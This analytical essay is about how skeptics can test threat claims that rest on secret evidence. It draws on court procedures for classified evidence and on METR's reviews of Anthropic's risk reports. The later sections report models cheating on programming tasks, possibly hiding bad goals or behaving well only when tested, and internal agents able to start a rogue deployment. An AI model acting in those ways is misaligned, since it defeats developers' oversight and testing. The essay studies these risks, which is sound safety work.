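A summary can mislead even if every sentence in it comes from the original. In October 2002, days before Congress voted to authorise war with Iraq, the US government published an unclassified paper on Iraq's weapons. Congress had just received the classified estimate on the same subject. The public couldn't compare the two until the Bush administration released the estimate's key judgments the following July.

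The classified estimate put Iraq's chemical weapons (CW) stockpile at between 100 and 500 metric tons, but prefaced the figure with "Although we have little specific information on Iraq's CW stockpile". The public paper omitted this admission and said that Saddam Hussein had probably stocked a few hundred tons. Officials also cut phrases such as "we judge" and "we assess" throughout the public paper, which made estimates read like facts.

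The public paper also left out most of the disagreement between the agencies. It omitted entirely that the Air Force's intelligence chief did not believe Iraq was developing drones mainly to spread chemical or biological agents. It did mention that some specialists thought Iraq had bought certain aluminium tubes for ordinary weapons and not for making nuclear fuel, but not that they included experts at the Energy Department, which knows more about that technology than most intelligence agencies do.

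The Senate intelligence committee compared the documents in 2004 and concluded that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' views to the public. Officials might have argued that they dropped the line about the stockpile because admitting how little they knew would have shown Iraq that they had few informants there. But leaving out the Air Force's doubts protected no obvious secret.

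Caveats are easy to lose because a summary has to be short and a caveat looks like detail. They are often the most useful part for a skeptic, since they show where the people who have seen the evidence think it is weak. They are also usually safe to publish, because a caveat such as "We tested only 12 people" does not help an attacker.

A later reader can correct a bad summary only if the original still exists. In Harkat's case, Canada's intelligence service summarised intercepted conversations and then destroyed the recordings and notes under its own policy. An appeal court excluded the summaries of conversations he had not taken part in. The Supreme Court readmitted them, so the judge's finding against him stood even though nobody could check those summaries against what the speakers had said.

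### What AI companies may leave out

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and, when they release a new model, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

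The duty to justify a redaction is useful because readers should learn from the justification whether a company is hiding something dangerous or something commercially valuable. But a company could satisfy this duty with a vague phrase, and no outsider can object before publication.

The Californian law does not give any official an automatic right to read the unredacted documents, though the attorney general, who enforces it, could presumably demand them in an investigation. Companies also send the state's emergency services office only a summary of their assessment of the risks from models they use internally, and the public cannot obtain that summary through a records request.

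SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that dropped an important caveat from a summary might therefore break the law. But before anyone could enforce it, they would have to learn that the caveat existed, probably from a whistleblower.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version legislators first passed in June 2025 would have let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division ask for a company's safety protocol, redacted only where federal law required it. Amendments agreed when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill brought it much closer to California's law, including on redactions.

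Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI give the European Commission's AI Office their full safety frameworks and model reports, but publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce serious risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information if published, and the code does not make them explain each removal to the public. The AI Office can compare the two versions and would notice a missing caveat. Companies can also let an outside group make this comparison, as Anthropic did when METR assessed its redactions.

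All three systems leave the company to write the public version. None gives anybody the special advocate's role of arguing for more disclosure.

### One threat model at five levels of detail

An invented example shows how much each extra piece of information helps a skeptic. Suppose a company warns that its chatbot could help an amateur secretly ruin a rival's sponge cake at a village baking contest. The company wants the village to ban chatbots from the tent.

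| Level | What the company discloses | What a skeptic can object |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Conclusion | The chatbot could help a novice ruin a cake unnoticed. | Few people would want to. Novices can probably manage it already. |
| 2. Type of evidence | Novices tried it in a test kitchen, half with the chatbot and half with a search engine. | Did the company define "ruined" beforehand? Did the judges know who had used the chatbot? Was anyone guarding the ovens? |
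| 3. Size of the effect | 18 of 30 succeeded with the chatbot, and 6 of 30 without it. | A fifth managed without it. Would experienced bakers have gained anything? |
| 4. Obstacle that AI removes (**the summary becomes hazardous here**) | Novices usually act at the wrong moment, and the chatbot works out the right one. | Baking textbooks already explain the timing. Getting near the oven unseen is the harder part. |
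| 5. Method | Open the oven door for 20 seconds, 12 minutes into baking. | Bakers can try it, and may find that it fails in most ovens or with most recipes. |

At level 1 the skeptic, like AE, can do little more than deny the claim. At level 2 the skeptic can raise most of the standard objections to an experiment, and at level 3 the skeptic can judge whether the result matters. A good summary can also weaken the skeptic's case. A gap of 18 to 6 would arise by chance well under one time in a hundred, so the skeptic should probably drop the objection that the trial was too small.

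The first three levels give a saboteur almost nothing beyond the idea that ruining a cake is possible. Level 4 reveals that timing is the difficulty, and a saboteur who knows this can find the right minute by spoiling a few sponges at home. With a real weapon, a summary that names the step where most attackers fail could save them months of work on the wrong problem, even if it never explains how to do that step.

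That makes the courts' minimum for disclosure hard to copy. The training camp allegation gives a place and dates, so it is about as specific as level 4, but those details do not help anyone build a bomb.

A claimant can sometimes disclose only part of what it knows. Everyone knows that a cake saboteur has to get into the tent, reach the oven and then tamper with the cake. The company could say that its chatbot helps only with the tampering. The skeptic could still argue that a steward by the ovens would stop most attempts, and the saboteur would learn very little from this disclosure.

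The company should also publish its caveats at the lowest level of secrecy where they make sense. Suppose its trial had no stewards guarding the ovens, but stewards at a real contest would stop nine attempts in ten. The success rate would fall from 60% to 6% with the chatbot, and from 20% to 2% without it. The chatbot would still triple a novice's chances, but it would add 4 percentage points instead of 40. A summary that reported the trial accurately but didn't mention that it had no stewards would exaggerate the added danger tenfold.

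GAO's report on chatbots and attack plans roughly reached level 3, though it had no comparison group. For most AI threat models, a claimant could probably publish levels 2 and 3 in full and show the rest only to an advocate and an expert.

The panel could then use the American test to check whether the public summary was good enough. The expert would read only the summary, write down every serious objection, and then read the full file and add to the list. If nine of ten objections came from the summary alone, it gave skeptics substantially the same ability to argue as the full file would. If only one did, the company would have to disclose more or stop relying on the evidence. The panel could publish both counts without revealing the objections.

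## Cleared lawyers and experts on the doubting side

Even with a good summary, skeptics depend on someone else to read the file. American courts sometimes let the excluded person's own lawyer read it, if the lawyer passes a security check and promises to keep the contents secret. Unlike a British special advocate, this lawyer works for the client and can keep meeting the client after reading the file. An independent expert can sometimes read it on similar terms.

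### The rules for a cleared lawyer

In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled that prisoners at Guantánamo Bay could seek habeas corpus, a procedure in which the government must justify a detention to a judge. Much of the evidence against them was classified, so in September a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia issued the *Protective Order and Procedures for Counsel Access to Detainees* (2008), which set terms for their lawyers.

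A lawyer who has a security clearance and signs an undertaking to obey the order can read the classified evidence that the government hands over, but only in a secure office that the government pays for. The lawyer's notes, and anything the lawyer drafts from the file, must stay in that office. The lawyer can't discuss the contents by email or on an ordinary phone. A security officer supervises the office and may overhear conversations, but may repeat them only to report a breach or carry out the officer's duties under the order. When the case ends, the officer destroys the papers.

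The lawyer can't tell the prisoner anything classified unless the prisoner supplied it or the responsible agency agrees to declassify it. If the lawyer reads in the file that the prisoner stayed at a certain guesthouse, the lawyer can presumably ask him where he stayed that summer, but not whether he stayed there. Even so, the lawyer can ask much more than a special advocate can without permission.

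Lawyers for different prisoners may also share classified information with one another when their cases require it, although the government can object. This lets them compare files from different cases, as Rachel Toney did in al-Libi's case, without first asking a judge.

The duty of secrecy continues after the lawyer leaves the case. If part of the file leaks, the lawyer may discuss what has become public. They may not confirm or contradict it based on what they read in the file, or reveal that they have seen the original. A lawyer who breaks these rules can lose their clearance and face civil and criminal penalties.

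### Winning and losing at Guantánamo

*No Hearing Habeas* (Denbeaux, Hafetz and colleagues, 2012) covers 46 prisoners' cases in which a judge had to rule on disputed facts. Prisoners won 20 of 34 cases (59%) before an appeal ruling in July 2010 and one of 12 (8%) after it. The appeal court later set that one win aside. A press release from Seton Hall Law, where the researchers worked, gives the earlier rate as 56%, but their list of cases supports 59%.

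The early American record looks far better than the Israeli one, where judges read secret evidence on their own and ordered no releases. But the two groups of prisoners may have been very different, and five of the 20 American wins came on one day, in a group of six men. Still, the American cases show that judges can rule against a government on security evidence when somebody contests it.

The 2010 ruling, *Al-Adahi v. Obama*, came from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Mohammed Al-Adahi, a Yemeni security guard, admitted that he had met Osama bin Laden twice, stayed at an al-Qaeda guesthouse and attended a training camp, but denied belonging to the group. The trial judge considered each fact separately, found that none was enough to prove membership, and ordered his release. The appeals court reversed the decision because each fact made the others stronger evidence.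 It borrowed a mathematician's example, in which a person picked at random from a phone book is unlikely to weigh over 250 pounds, but the chance is considerably higher if that person is over six feet four.

The appeal judges were right about the mathematics. Suppose a company's file contains three test results, each four times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. Any one of them alone would raise a skeptic's estimate from 5% to only about 17%. All three together would raise it to about 77% if they are independent. A cleared skeptic who dismissed them one by one would repeat the lower-court judge's mistake in Al-Adahi. However, if all three depend on the same faulty measurement, they count as little more than one result.

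Better reasoning of this kind could by itself have made judges side with the government more often. The later cases may also have been stronger. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, since it would produce a gap that large well under 1% of the time. A critic at Lawfare complained that the Seton Hall researchers assumed the ruling had done harm without demonstrating it, and the study's lead author had represented detainees.

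Judges also rejected the government's four most common allegations less often, 14% of the time after the ruling compared with 40% before. More than half of that drop came from judges saying nothing about an allegation's weight rather than accepting it more often.

### When the judge must presume the record is accurate

The appeal court, the D.C. Circuit, went further in *Latif v. Obama* (2011). The case against Adnan Latif, another Yemeni, rested on an official report of an interview in which he supposedly admitted that the Taliban had trained him. Latif said that he had travelled for medical treatment, and that officials had misunderstood him or attributed someone else's words to him. The trial judge doubted that the report reflected what Latif had said and ruled for him.

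The appeal court held, by two votes to one, that the judge should have presumed the report accurate unless Latif could show otherwise. The presumption covers only whether the official correctly identified the speaker and summarised the words. A judge can still find that the speaker lied or spoke under duress. The majority had some reason to trust this report, because Latif later gave interrogators the same home town and mother's name, and much the same route.

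Judge David Tatel dissented, arguing that courts presume tax receipts and court records are accurate because judges know how officials produce them, whereas this report came from "a clandestine method that we know almost nothing about". According to SCOTUSblog's *Major win for U.S. on detainees*, he feared that the rule came "perilously close" to treating whatever the government says as true.

The presumption can't explain the 8% figure, because all 12 of the later rulings came before the presumption. But it shows how a cleared lawyer can read the key document and still be unable to challenge it. The best way to prove the report wrong was to compare it with the notes it was based on, which the government had not produced at trial. The government later said that it had found the notes and that they confirmed the report, but Latif had already had his hearing by then.

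If a panel presumed that an AI company's summaries of its tests were accurate, a cleared skeptic would need the raw transcripts, or permission to rerun the tests, to challenge them. A fairer rule would let the panel presume accuracy only after an outsider had compared a random sample of the summaries with the transcripts.

The public had trouble judging the dispute too. SCOTUSblog reported that censors had blacked out a quarter of the majority's opinion, including almost all of ten pages on the evidence. A version released the following April restored some of the missing text, including the sentence explaining the basis of the government's case.

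### Reading the code without running it

Commercial courts use a similar arrangement for trade secrets. When one chip maker sues another, for example, a judge can issue a protective order that lets the rival's outside lawyers and independent experts, but not its engineers, see the designs. The parties often agree on the terms, since each has secrets to protect.

In the New Jersey case of Corey Pickett, prosecutors wanted to use DNA evidence analysed by TrueAllele, a program that estimates whose DNA is in samples too complex for older methods. The Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic (2021) explains that the state wanted to show that scientists generally accepted the program without letting Pickett's side see its source code. Pickett asked for a protective order that would let his expert evaluate the program after promising secrecy. The program's maker, Cybergenetics, objected that the code was a trade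 secret, and the two sides could not agree.

The dispute was partly over what the expert could do with the code. A case summary, *State v. Pickett*, lists the defence expert's objections to the proposed terms. He could not have compiled or run the code, or emailed specialists in biology and statistics about it. He would also have been automatically liable for any breach, a term he thought no expert would accept. The defence could have said that an expert had inspected the program, but the terms would have kept him from doing most of what an inspection is for.

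The trial judge refused to order the company to disclose its code. Three appeal judges disagreed in the New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). Crowell Trade Secrets Trends' *New Jersey Appeals Court Rules That Defendant Can Review the Proprietary DNA* (2021) quotes their view that without the code, a defendant's right to a complete defence "may be substantially compromised". They sent the case back so that the trial court could order the company to produce the code.

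For an AI threat model, the equivalent of running the code is running the AI model. A skeptic who can only read selected conversations between testers and a chatbot can't tell how often the chatbot gives useful answers, or whether a search engine would have done as well. The skeptic should ask to put new questions to the same version of the model, inside the company's secure system if necessary. The skeptic also needs a way to consult specialists. The company could clear several in advance, or check the skeptic's questions for dangerous details before they go to uncleared ones.

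### The hydrogen bomb article

Disclosing TrueAllele's code could have cost its maker money, but a secret that came before an American judge in 1979 might have helped a country build a hydrogen bomb.

*The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine with a circulation of about 40,000, had commissioned an article from Howard Morland, a freelance writer. Morland had an economics degree, had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry, and had never held a security clearance. Over six months he worked out how a hydrogen bomb operates by piecing together what he learned from visiting weapons plants and interviewing government employees. He and his editors thought secrecy was keeping the public out of the debate about nuclear weapons.

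In February the magazine asked the Department of Energy to check the article's technical details. The department replied that much of the article was secret and offered to help rewrite those parts. The editors refused, and the government sued to stop publication. American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out alone.

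The government claimed that the article would help other countries get the bomb, and it gave its detailed reasons in sworn statements. The most important of these were classified, and the judge considered them in a closed hearing. The magazine's lawyers accepted clearances so that they could take part. Morland and the editors refused because they would have had to sign agreements that could have prevented them from publishing. So the lawyers read the government's secret criticisms of the article but could not discuss them with Morland, who had written it.

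The scientists disagreed about whether the article revealed anything new. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate in physics, wrote on the government's behalf that the article described essential features of the bomb that were not in the public literature. Theodore Postol, who worked at a government laboratory, replied on the magazine's behalf that any competent physicist could derive the information from an encyclopedia entry.

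The magazine had no expert who knew from experience how such weapons worked. Then Ray Kidder, a weapon designer at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, unexpectedly came forward and disputed the government's arguments in detail. He had already been campaigning quietly to declassify some of the physics involved. The magazine was lucky, since almost everyone with his knowledge worked on the government's weapons programmes. Skeptics of an AI company may likewise find that their best expert is one of its own dissenting employees.

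### The judge's reasoning about irreversible harm

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), heard in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, Judge Robert Warren read the statements but did not have the experts cross-examined. He also rejected a proposal to appoint an expert panel, which he thought would "merely proliferate the opinions" already on both sides. That seems a mistake, because two groups of scientists were contradicting each other about what was in print, and questioning them together might at least have narrowed the disagreement.

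Warren accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building the bomb requires a large industry and many skilled people. But he found that it could help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and build the bomb sooner. Naming the obstacle in the village cake example creates the same kind of hazard. Warren also saw no reason the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

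His main argument was the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the article would damage press freedom, but a later court could correct that mistake, whereas nobody could undo the harm if he wrongly allowed an article that "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He first offered the two sides ten days of mediation by a cleared panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge. They did not reach an agreement, and he issued the injunction. As far as he knew, no American court had restrained a publication in this way before.

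The argument is strong when the danger is plausible and a delay would prevent it, but it leaves out how much the injunction would help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publication had one chance in 10,000 of leading to a nuclear disaster, and that someone else was 90% likely to publish the same facts soon anyway. Stopping the magazine would then remove only about a one-in-100,000 chance of disaster. Even that may be worth a great deal when the danger is nuclear war, but a claimant can then win by describing a worse catastrophe instead of producing better evidence. Someone who makes this argument about AI should therefore have to show both how bad the danger is and how much secrecy reduces it.

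### How the case collapsed

The lawsuit helped spread the secret. In April, scientists at Argonne, another government laboratory, warned a senator that the government had tacitly confirmed that Morland's design was largely right. They said outsiders could not have learned this from unclassified information. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but a student newspaper in Berkeley published it in June.

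Meanwhile, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed weapons report on the shelves of the library at Los Alamos, where the government designs nuclear weapons. The government said it had declassified the report by mistake. Warren ruled that the mistake did not put the contents in the public domain and kept the injunction in place. The magazine could not get a quick appeal because its lawyers had given up the right to one. Morland and the editors learned this only from the court.

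Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, then wrote to another senator with his own design. He had used public sources and had not seen Morland's article. On September 16 a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published his letter, and the government dropped the case. Morland's article appeared that November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*.

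Hansen's letter is good evidence for the magazine's claim that a persistent amateur could work out much of the secret. It is an imperfect test because he wrote after months of publicity and his design was not as good as Morland's. It also doesn't prove that Bethe was wrong in March about what was already in print. The injunction seems to have delayed publication by about six months, while the lawsuit made it widely known that the article was worth reading.

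### The bargain for an AI skeptic

Suppose the company that says its chatbot could help start a pandemic offers to let a skeptic read its file on terms like those for cleared lawyers at Guantánamo. Companies already give access to some reviewers they choose, but skeptics would choose this one. The reviewer could look for missing caveats and weak experiments, and raise specific objections with the company.

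In return, the skeptic would give up a lot of freedom to speak. If a garbled version of the threat model spread online, the skeptic could not correct it. A biologist might also struggle to publish later work on the same subject, because the company could suspect that an idea came from its file. To guard against that suspicion, the biologist could leave a dated copy of their notes and research plans with a lawyer before reading the file. The agreement could also list exactly which facts are secret and let the biologist discuss each one once it becomes public.

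Some skeptics will refuse access, as Morland did. The company might then say that its critics turned down a chance to see the evidence. Whether that is fair depends on the terms. If the agreement banned any public verdict, refusing to sign it gives outsiders no reason to think the evidence is good. But a critic who refused despite being free to test the model and publish a verdict looks more like someone who would rather not know. A group of skeptics can do what the magazine did and have a few members accept access while the others decline it and keep writing.

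Leaks are a bigger worry than they were with Morland, because he already had his secret and an AI skeptic would learn it by being given access. A sincere skeptic who reads the evidence and still thinks the danger is imaginary will see little harm in publishing it. The company could reasonably prefer a critic who, like Kidder, has a record of keeping secrets while arguing against their secrecy. But it should not exaggerate the extra risk. None of the disclosures that ended the *Progressive* case is known to have come from the magazine's cleared lawyers. If 200 employees already know the secret and a skeptic is no more likely to leak than they are, admitting two skeptics adds about 1% to the risk.

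### Ellsberg's warning

Access to secrets may also change how a skeptic thinks. Daniel Ellsberg read highly classified material as an analyst and government adviser before he leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In his memoir, he recalled warning Henry Kissinger about the effects of reading such material. This was in 1968, shortly before Kissinger became national security adviser.

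Ellsberg told Kissinger that he would first feel exhilarated by the new information, then foolish for having written about these subjects without it. Soon he would think everyone who lacked it was a fool. After a few years he would discover the secret material was often incomplete or wrong. By then he would find it hard to learn from people without clearances, because he would keep wondering what they would say if they knew what he knew.

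Ellsberg accepted some secrecy. During the *Progressive* case, he told Morland that he thought nuclear weapon designs should stay secret. The account of his warning to Kissinger is one man's recollection, written down decades later. It fits what Travers and colleagues found about secrecy, though their results for intelligence professionals were mixed.

A cleared AI skeptic would probably spend weeks on the file rather than years, which may limit the effect. The skeptic could also record a probability for the threat model before reading the file and another soon after. They could then spend a day answering objections from critics who have not seen the file, using only public information, and record a third. If the estimate rises sharply after the reading and falls back after the objections, the secrecy may have impressed the skeptic more than the evidence did.

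### Whether other skeptics would believe the one who went in

Other skeptics may suspect that the company charmed or frightened the person who saw the evidence. In the earlier example, agreement from a hostile reviewer raised a skeptic's estimate from 9.5% to 42%. If there is a 30% chance that access makes the hostile reviewer friendly, the reviewer would endorse a real danger with probability 0.76 and a false one with probability 0.25. Agreement would then raise the estimate to only about 24%.

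If the same person is still unconvinced after seeing the evidence, the estimate falls to about 3.3%, almost the same as it would be without the suspicion of capture. So fear of capture is a good reason to give less weight to a cleared skeptic's conversion, but not to ignore their dissent. A conversion would carry more weight if the person risked their reputation among other skeptics by changing their mind.

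These arrangements fail if the skeptic cannot report a verdict. Before the skeptic sees the evidence, the two sides could agree on a few statements that the skeptic may publish without further permission: the evidence supports the company's claim, it does not, or the company showed too little to tell. The skeptic could add a probability and say whether the company allowed new tests.

Even a sentence like that can be risky, because a well-known critic's change of mind could tell attackers that a method works, just as the government's behaviour in 1979 suggested to outsiders that Morland had got the design right. The skeptic should therefore give a verdict on a broad claim, such as whether the chatbot substantially helps novices, and not on a particular method that someone has already described in public.

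## Outside reviewers inside AI companies

A few outsiders read AI companies' private files and publish their conclusions, although the companies choose who gets access. One is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Since 2025 it has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models, and in early 2026 it examined four companies at once.

### From private draft to published review

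In 2025 Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. It used "sabotage" to mean actions a model takes on its own, against its developers' intentions, that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might hide a weakness in the company's code or corrupt the data that will train its successor.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the review process. On August 20 Anthropic gave a small METR team the draft report with the planned redactions, and soon afterwards a critique by one of Anthropic's internal teams. METR then asked Anthropic to confirm each item on a checklist of assumptions that METR's judgement would depend on. One was that nobody had trained the model to conceal a relevant ability. Others concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning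 it writes out before it answers. If Anthropic had penalised the model for writing down bad intentions, the model might have kept the intentions and stopped writing about them.

Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked into it again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer may well have been an honest mistake, but it would probably have stood if nobody outside the company had asked.

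METR also wanted to compare the company's answers with what its employees believed. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers, and Anthropic asked for volunteers. METR could also contact other employees privately. By the time it published, it had interviewed one person, who did not substantially contradict the checklist. The method is good, but the sample was very small. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimate of how much more computing power had gone into one model than another, adjusted for better algorithms.

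An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant problems with Anthropic's report. The published review lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones, some of them new, because Anthropic had fixed or answered many of the original problems. This gave the public a better report, but readers can't see most of the mistakes in Anthropic's first draft, so they can't use them to judge how carefully the company reasons when no outsider is checking.

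METR agreed that the risk of sabotage was low. It has also said that its practices at the time would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review.

### Four criteria for redactions

The next sabotage review, of Claude Opus 4.6, took about a month. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic shared a draft on February 11, 2026, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR sent back a draft review on February 25. Anthropic revised its report by March 3, and METR submitted an updated review the next day. METR mentions no interviews this time.

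Anthropic let METR read the passages it planned to remove from the public version. METR judged the redactions by the same four criteria as in 2025:

| Criterion | Question | METR's finding for Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | What did the company remove, and how much? | Five passages, each marked with a footnote |
| Justification | Are the stated reasons accurate? | Mostly. Anthropic labelled four as intellectual property, though one of these was only commercially sensitive. It labelled the fifth as public safety, and METR would have added operational security. |
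| Balance | Do the company's reasons outweigh the public's interest in reading the text? | Yes for all five, though Anthropic could have published part of one at little cost |
| Materiality | Do the redactions bear on METR's disagreements with the report? | The redacted text had no large influence on METR's conclusions |

Materiality is the most useful of the four criteria for a skeptic. If the hidden passages hardly affected METR's view, a skeptic can judge most of the argument from the public text.

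In 2025, the redactions that mattered covered how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR asked Anthropic to summarise that evidence. Anthropic added some details and said it had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power. Readers were not given this important number, and METR had been unable to verify it.

### The objections readers can't follow

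METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 acting against its developers' intentions was very low but not negligible. It thought several of the supporting claims were weak without further work.

One was that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. METR was uncertain about this, because a model may behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested. METR had also seen bad behaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, though none of it was severe. On one set of long programming tasks, for instance, the model cheated in more than 10% of METR's runs.

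METR also found little evidence for an upper limit on the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Five had originally said this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after the company followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them. It knew about the original answers from a document Anthropic had already published, so a careful outsider could have raised the same objection.

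METR withdrew two other objections for reasons that outsiders cannot fully check, after Anthropic sent it information that is not in the public report. The first was about why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models. Anthropic told METR something about the cause that satisfied it, but readers never learn what the cause was. The second was about whether the model writes about its cheating when it cheats. METR reported that it generally does, and that one short sentence was enough to let readers follow the decision. METR could perhaps have negotiated a similar sentence for the first objection.

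Anthropic also privately volunteered information that damaged its own credibility, as a duty of candour would require. It told METR that a published experiment, on whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed, had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill. METR became slightly less worried about that skill and slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered mistakes in the company's other experiments.

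Anthropic also had the right to veto the whole review but did not use it. METR reworded only one minor objection, to reveal less about how the model had been trained. METR was free throughout to say publicly that it was doing the review, so a veto would have left the review noticeably missing.

METR came closest to rejecting one of Anthropic's arguments in May 2026. Anthropic had claimed that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR wrote that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support this claim, and that it would probably have disagreed with the claim without other evidence. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It published its original review alongside an updated one and recommended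 that readers use the original, so readers can see what METR wrote before the update.

### Four companies at once

In most of these reviews, METR assessed a document the company had written, but in its largest exercise in early 2026, METR started from its own questions. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between February 16 and March 16. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and private information on how it used and monitored them.

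METR asked whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. It expected that to change substantially within months.

No company could veto the public report, but METR let each one leave the exercise silently at any point before that company approved the use of its private information. Readers can't tell whether any companies besides the four in the report took part at first. This could be worse for outsiders than the veto over the Opus 4.6 review, since they wouldn't notice a silent departure. METR could fix this by naming the participants on the first day.

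The companies could also redact their own information or have METR make it anonymous. METR noted these changes only where it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions, which it admits was a subjective judgment. Some interesting supporting details were removed without any note.

METR also admits that it sometimes held back unflattering claims about a company when they were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It lists this among the effects of needing good relations with the companies, along with the silent exit and its reluctance to fight over redactions, although many careful writers would cut such claims anyway. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers still can't tell how much milder the report became.

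METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Its home page featured no second report on December 5. METR may still be working on one, and under the arrangement, outsiders would not necessarily know who had joined or left.

### A worrying finding with most of the evidence removed

On November 5, METR published something closer to a danger claim. Between August 12 and October 29, it had studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The speedup matters because AI that helps build better AI could make progress too fast for anyone to supervise. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews.

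Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

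The evidence that outsiders can examine leaves a lot of room for doubt. METR found that a score combining many benchmarks was rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the underlying rate had not changed. The scores of unreleased models make that argument hard to defend.

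Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A skeptic would probably want that part most, because the obvious objection to the finding is that a bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power or the time experiments take, will soon slow the company down again. Outsiders have not seen the evidence that METR saw on this.

METR discounted some alarming evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR treated this as very loose evidence, partly because a person can work faster without the company producing better models any sooner. Mowshowitz says that METR's team had not expected much acceleration. If so, their conclusion should persuade a skeptic more than it would if they had predicted it.

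METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic released in August. Brinsa reports that in the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below 2, and it considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public statement may have been literally true, but only a reader with both versions could see how close the estimate was to 2.

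METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds.

### When the company says the risk is high

Except in the study of research speed and the exercise with four companies, METR was testing a company's claim that a risk was low, whereas a reviewer of a private threat model would be testing a claim that a risk is high.

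METR is better suited to checking claims of safety than claims of danger. Its stated purpose is to inform the public about the risks of advanced AI, and nearly all its objections to Anthropic's reports were that the company had been too easily reassured. It therefore has a motive to find faults in a claim of safety. Many skeptics would expect it to be friendly to a claim of danger, and a friendly reviewer's agreement is worth much less than a hostile one's. The November study suggests that METR can question a dramatic result, but a single study is weak evidence of that.

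None of the reviews described here gave access to anyone who had publicly argued that AI catastrophe is unlikely. The nearest equivalent is METR's doubt that progress has sped up, which is much milder than doubting that AI could kill large numbers of people.

Redactions also matter more when the claim is alarming. Only one of the five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report was for public safety, and METR could honestly say that none of the five mattered much. If a company claims that its model can help a novice make a biological weapon, the public-safety redactions will probably contain the main evidence. A reviewer would then have to say that nearly all the material evidence was redacted, and the criteria offer no remedy for that.

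Waiting to see what happens is also a weaker test of a warning than of a safety claim. METR said it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That is sensible, because a badly misbehaving model would probably have caused some visible trouble by then. But suppose a company warns that its model has a 1% chance of contributing to a catastrophe within a year. Even if the warning is accurate, there is about a 99.9% chance that six weeks will pass without a catastrophe, so that outcome gives a skeptic almost no evidence about the warning.

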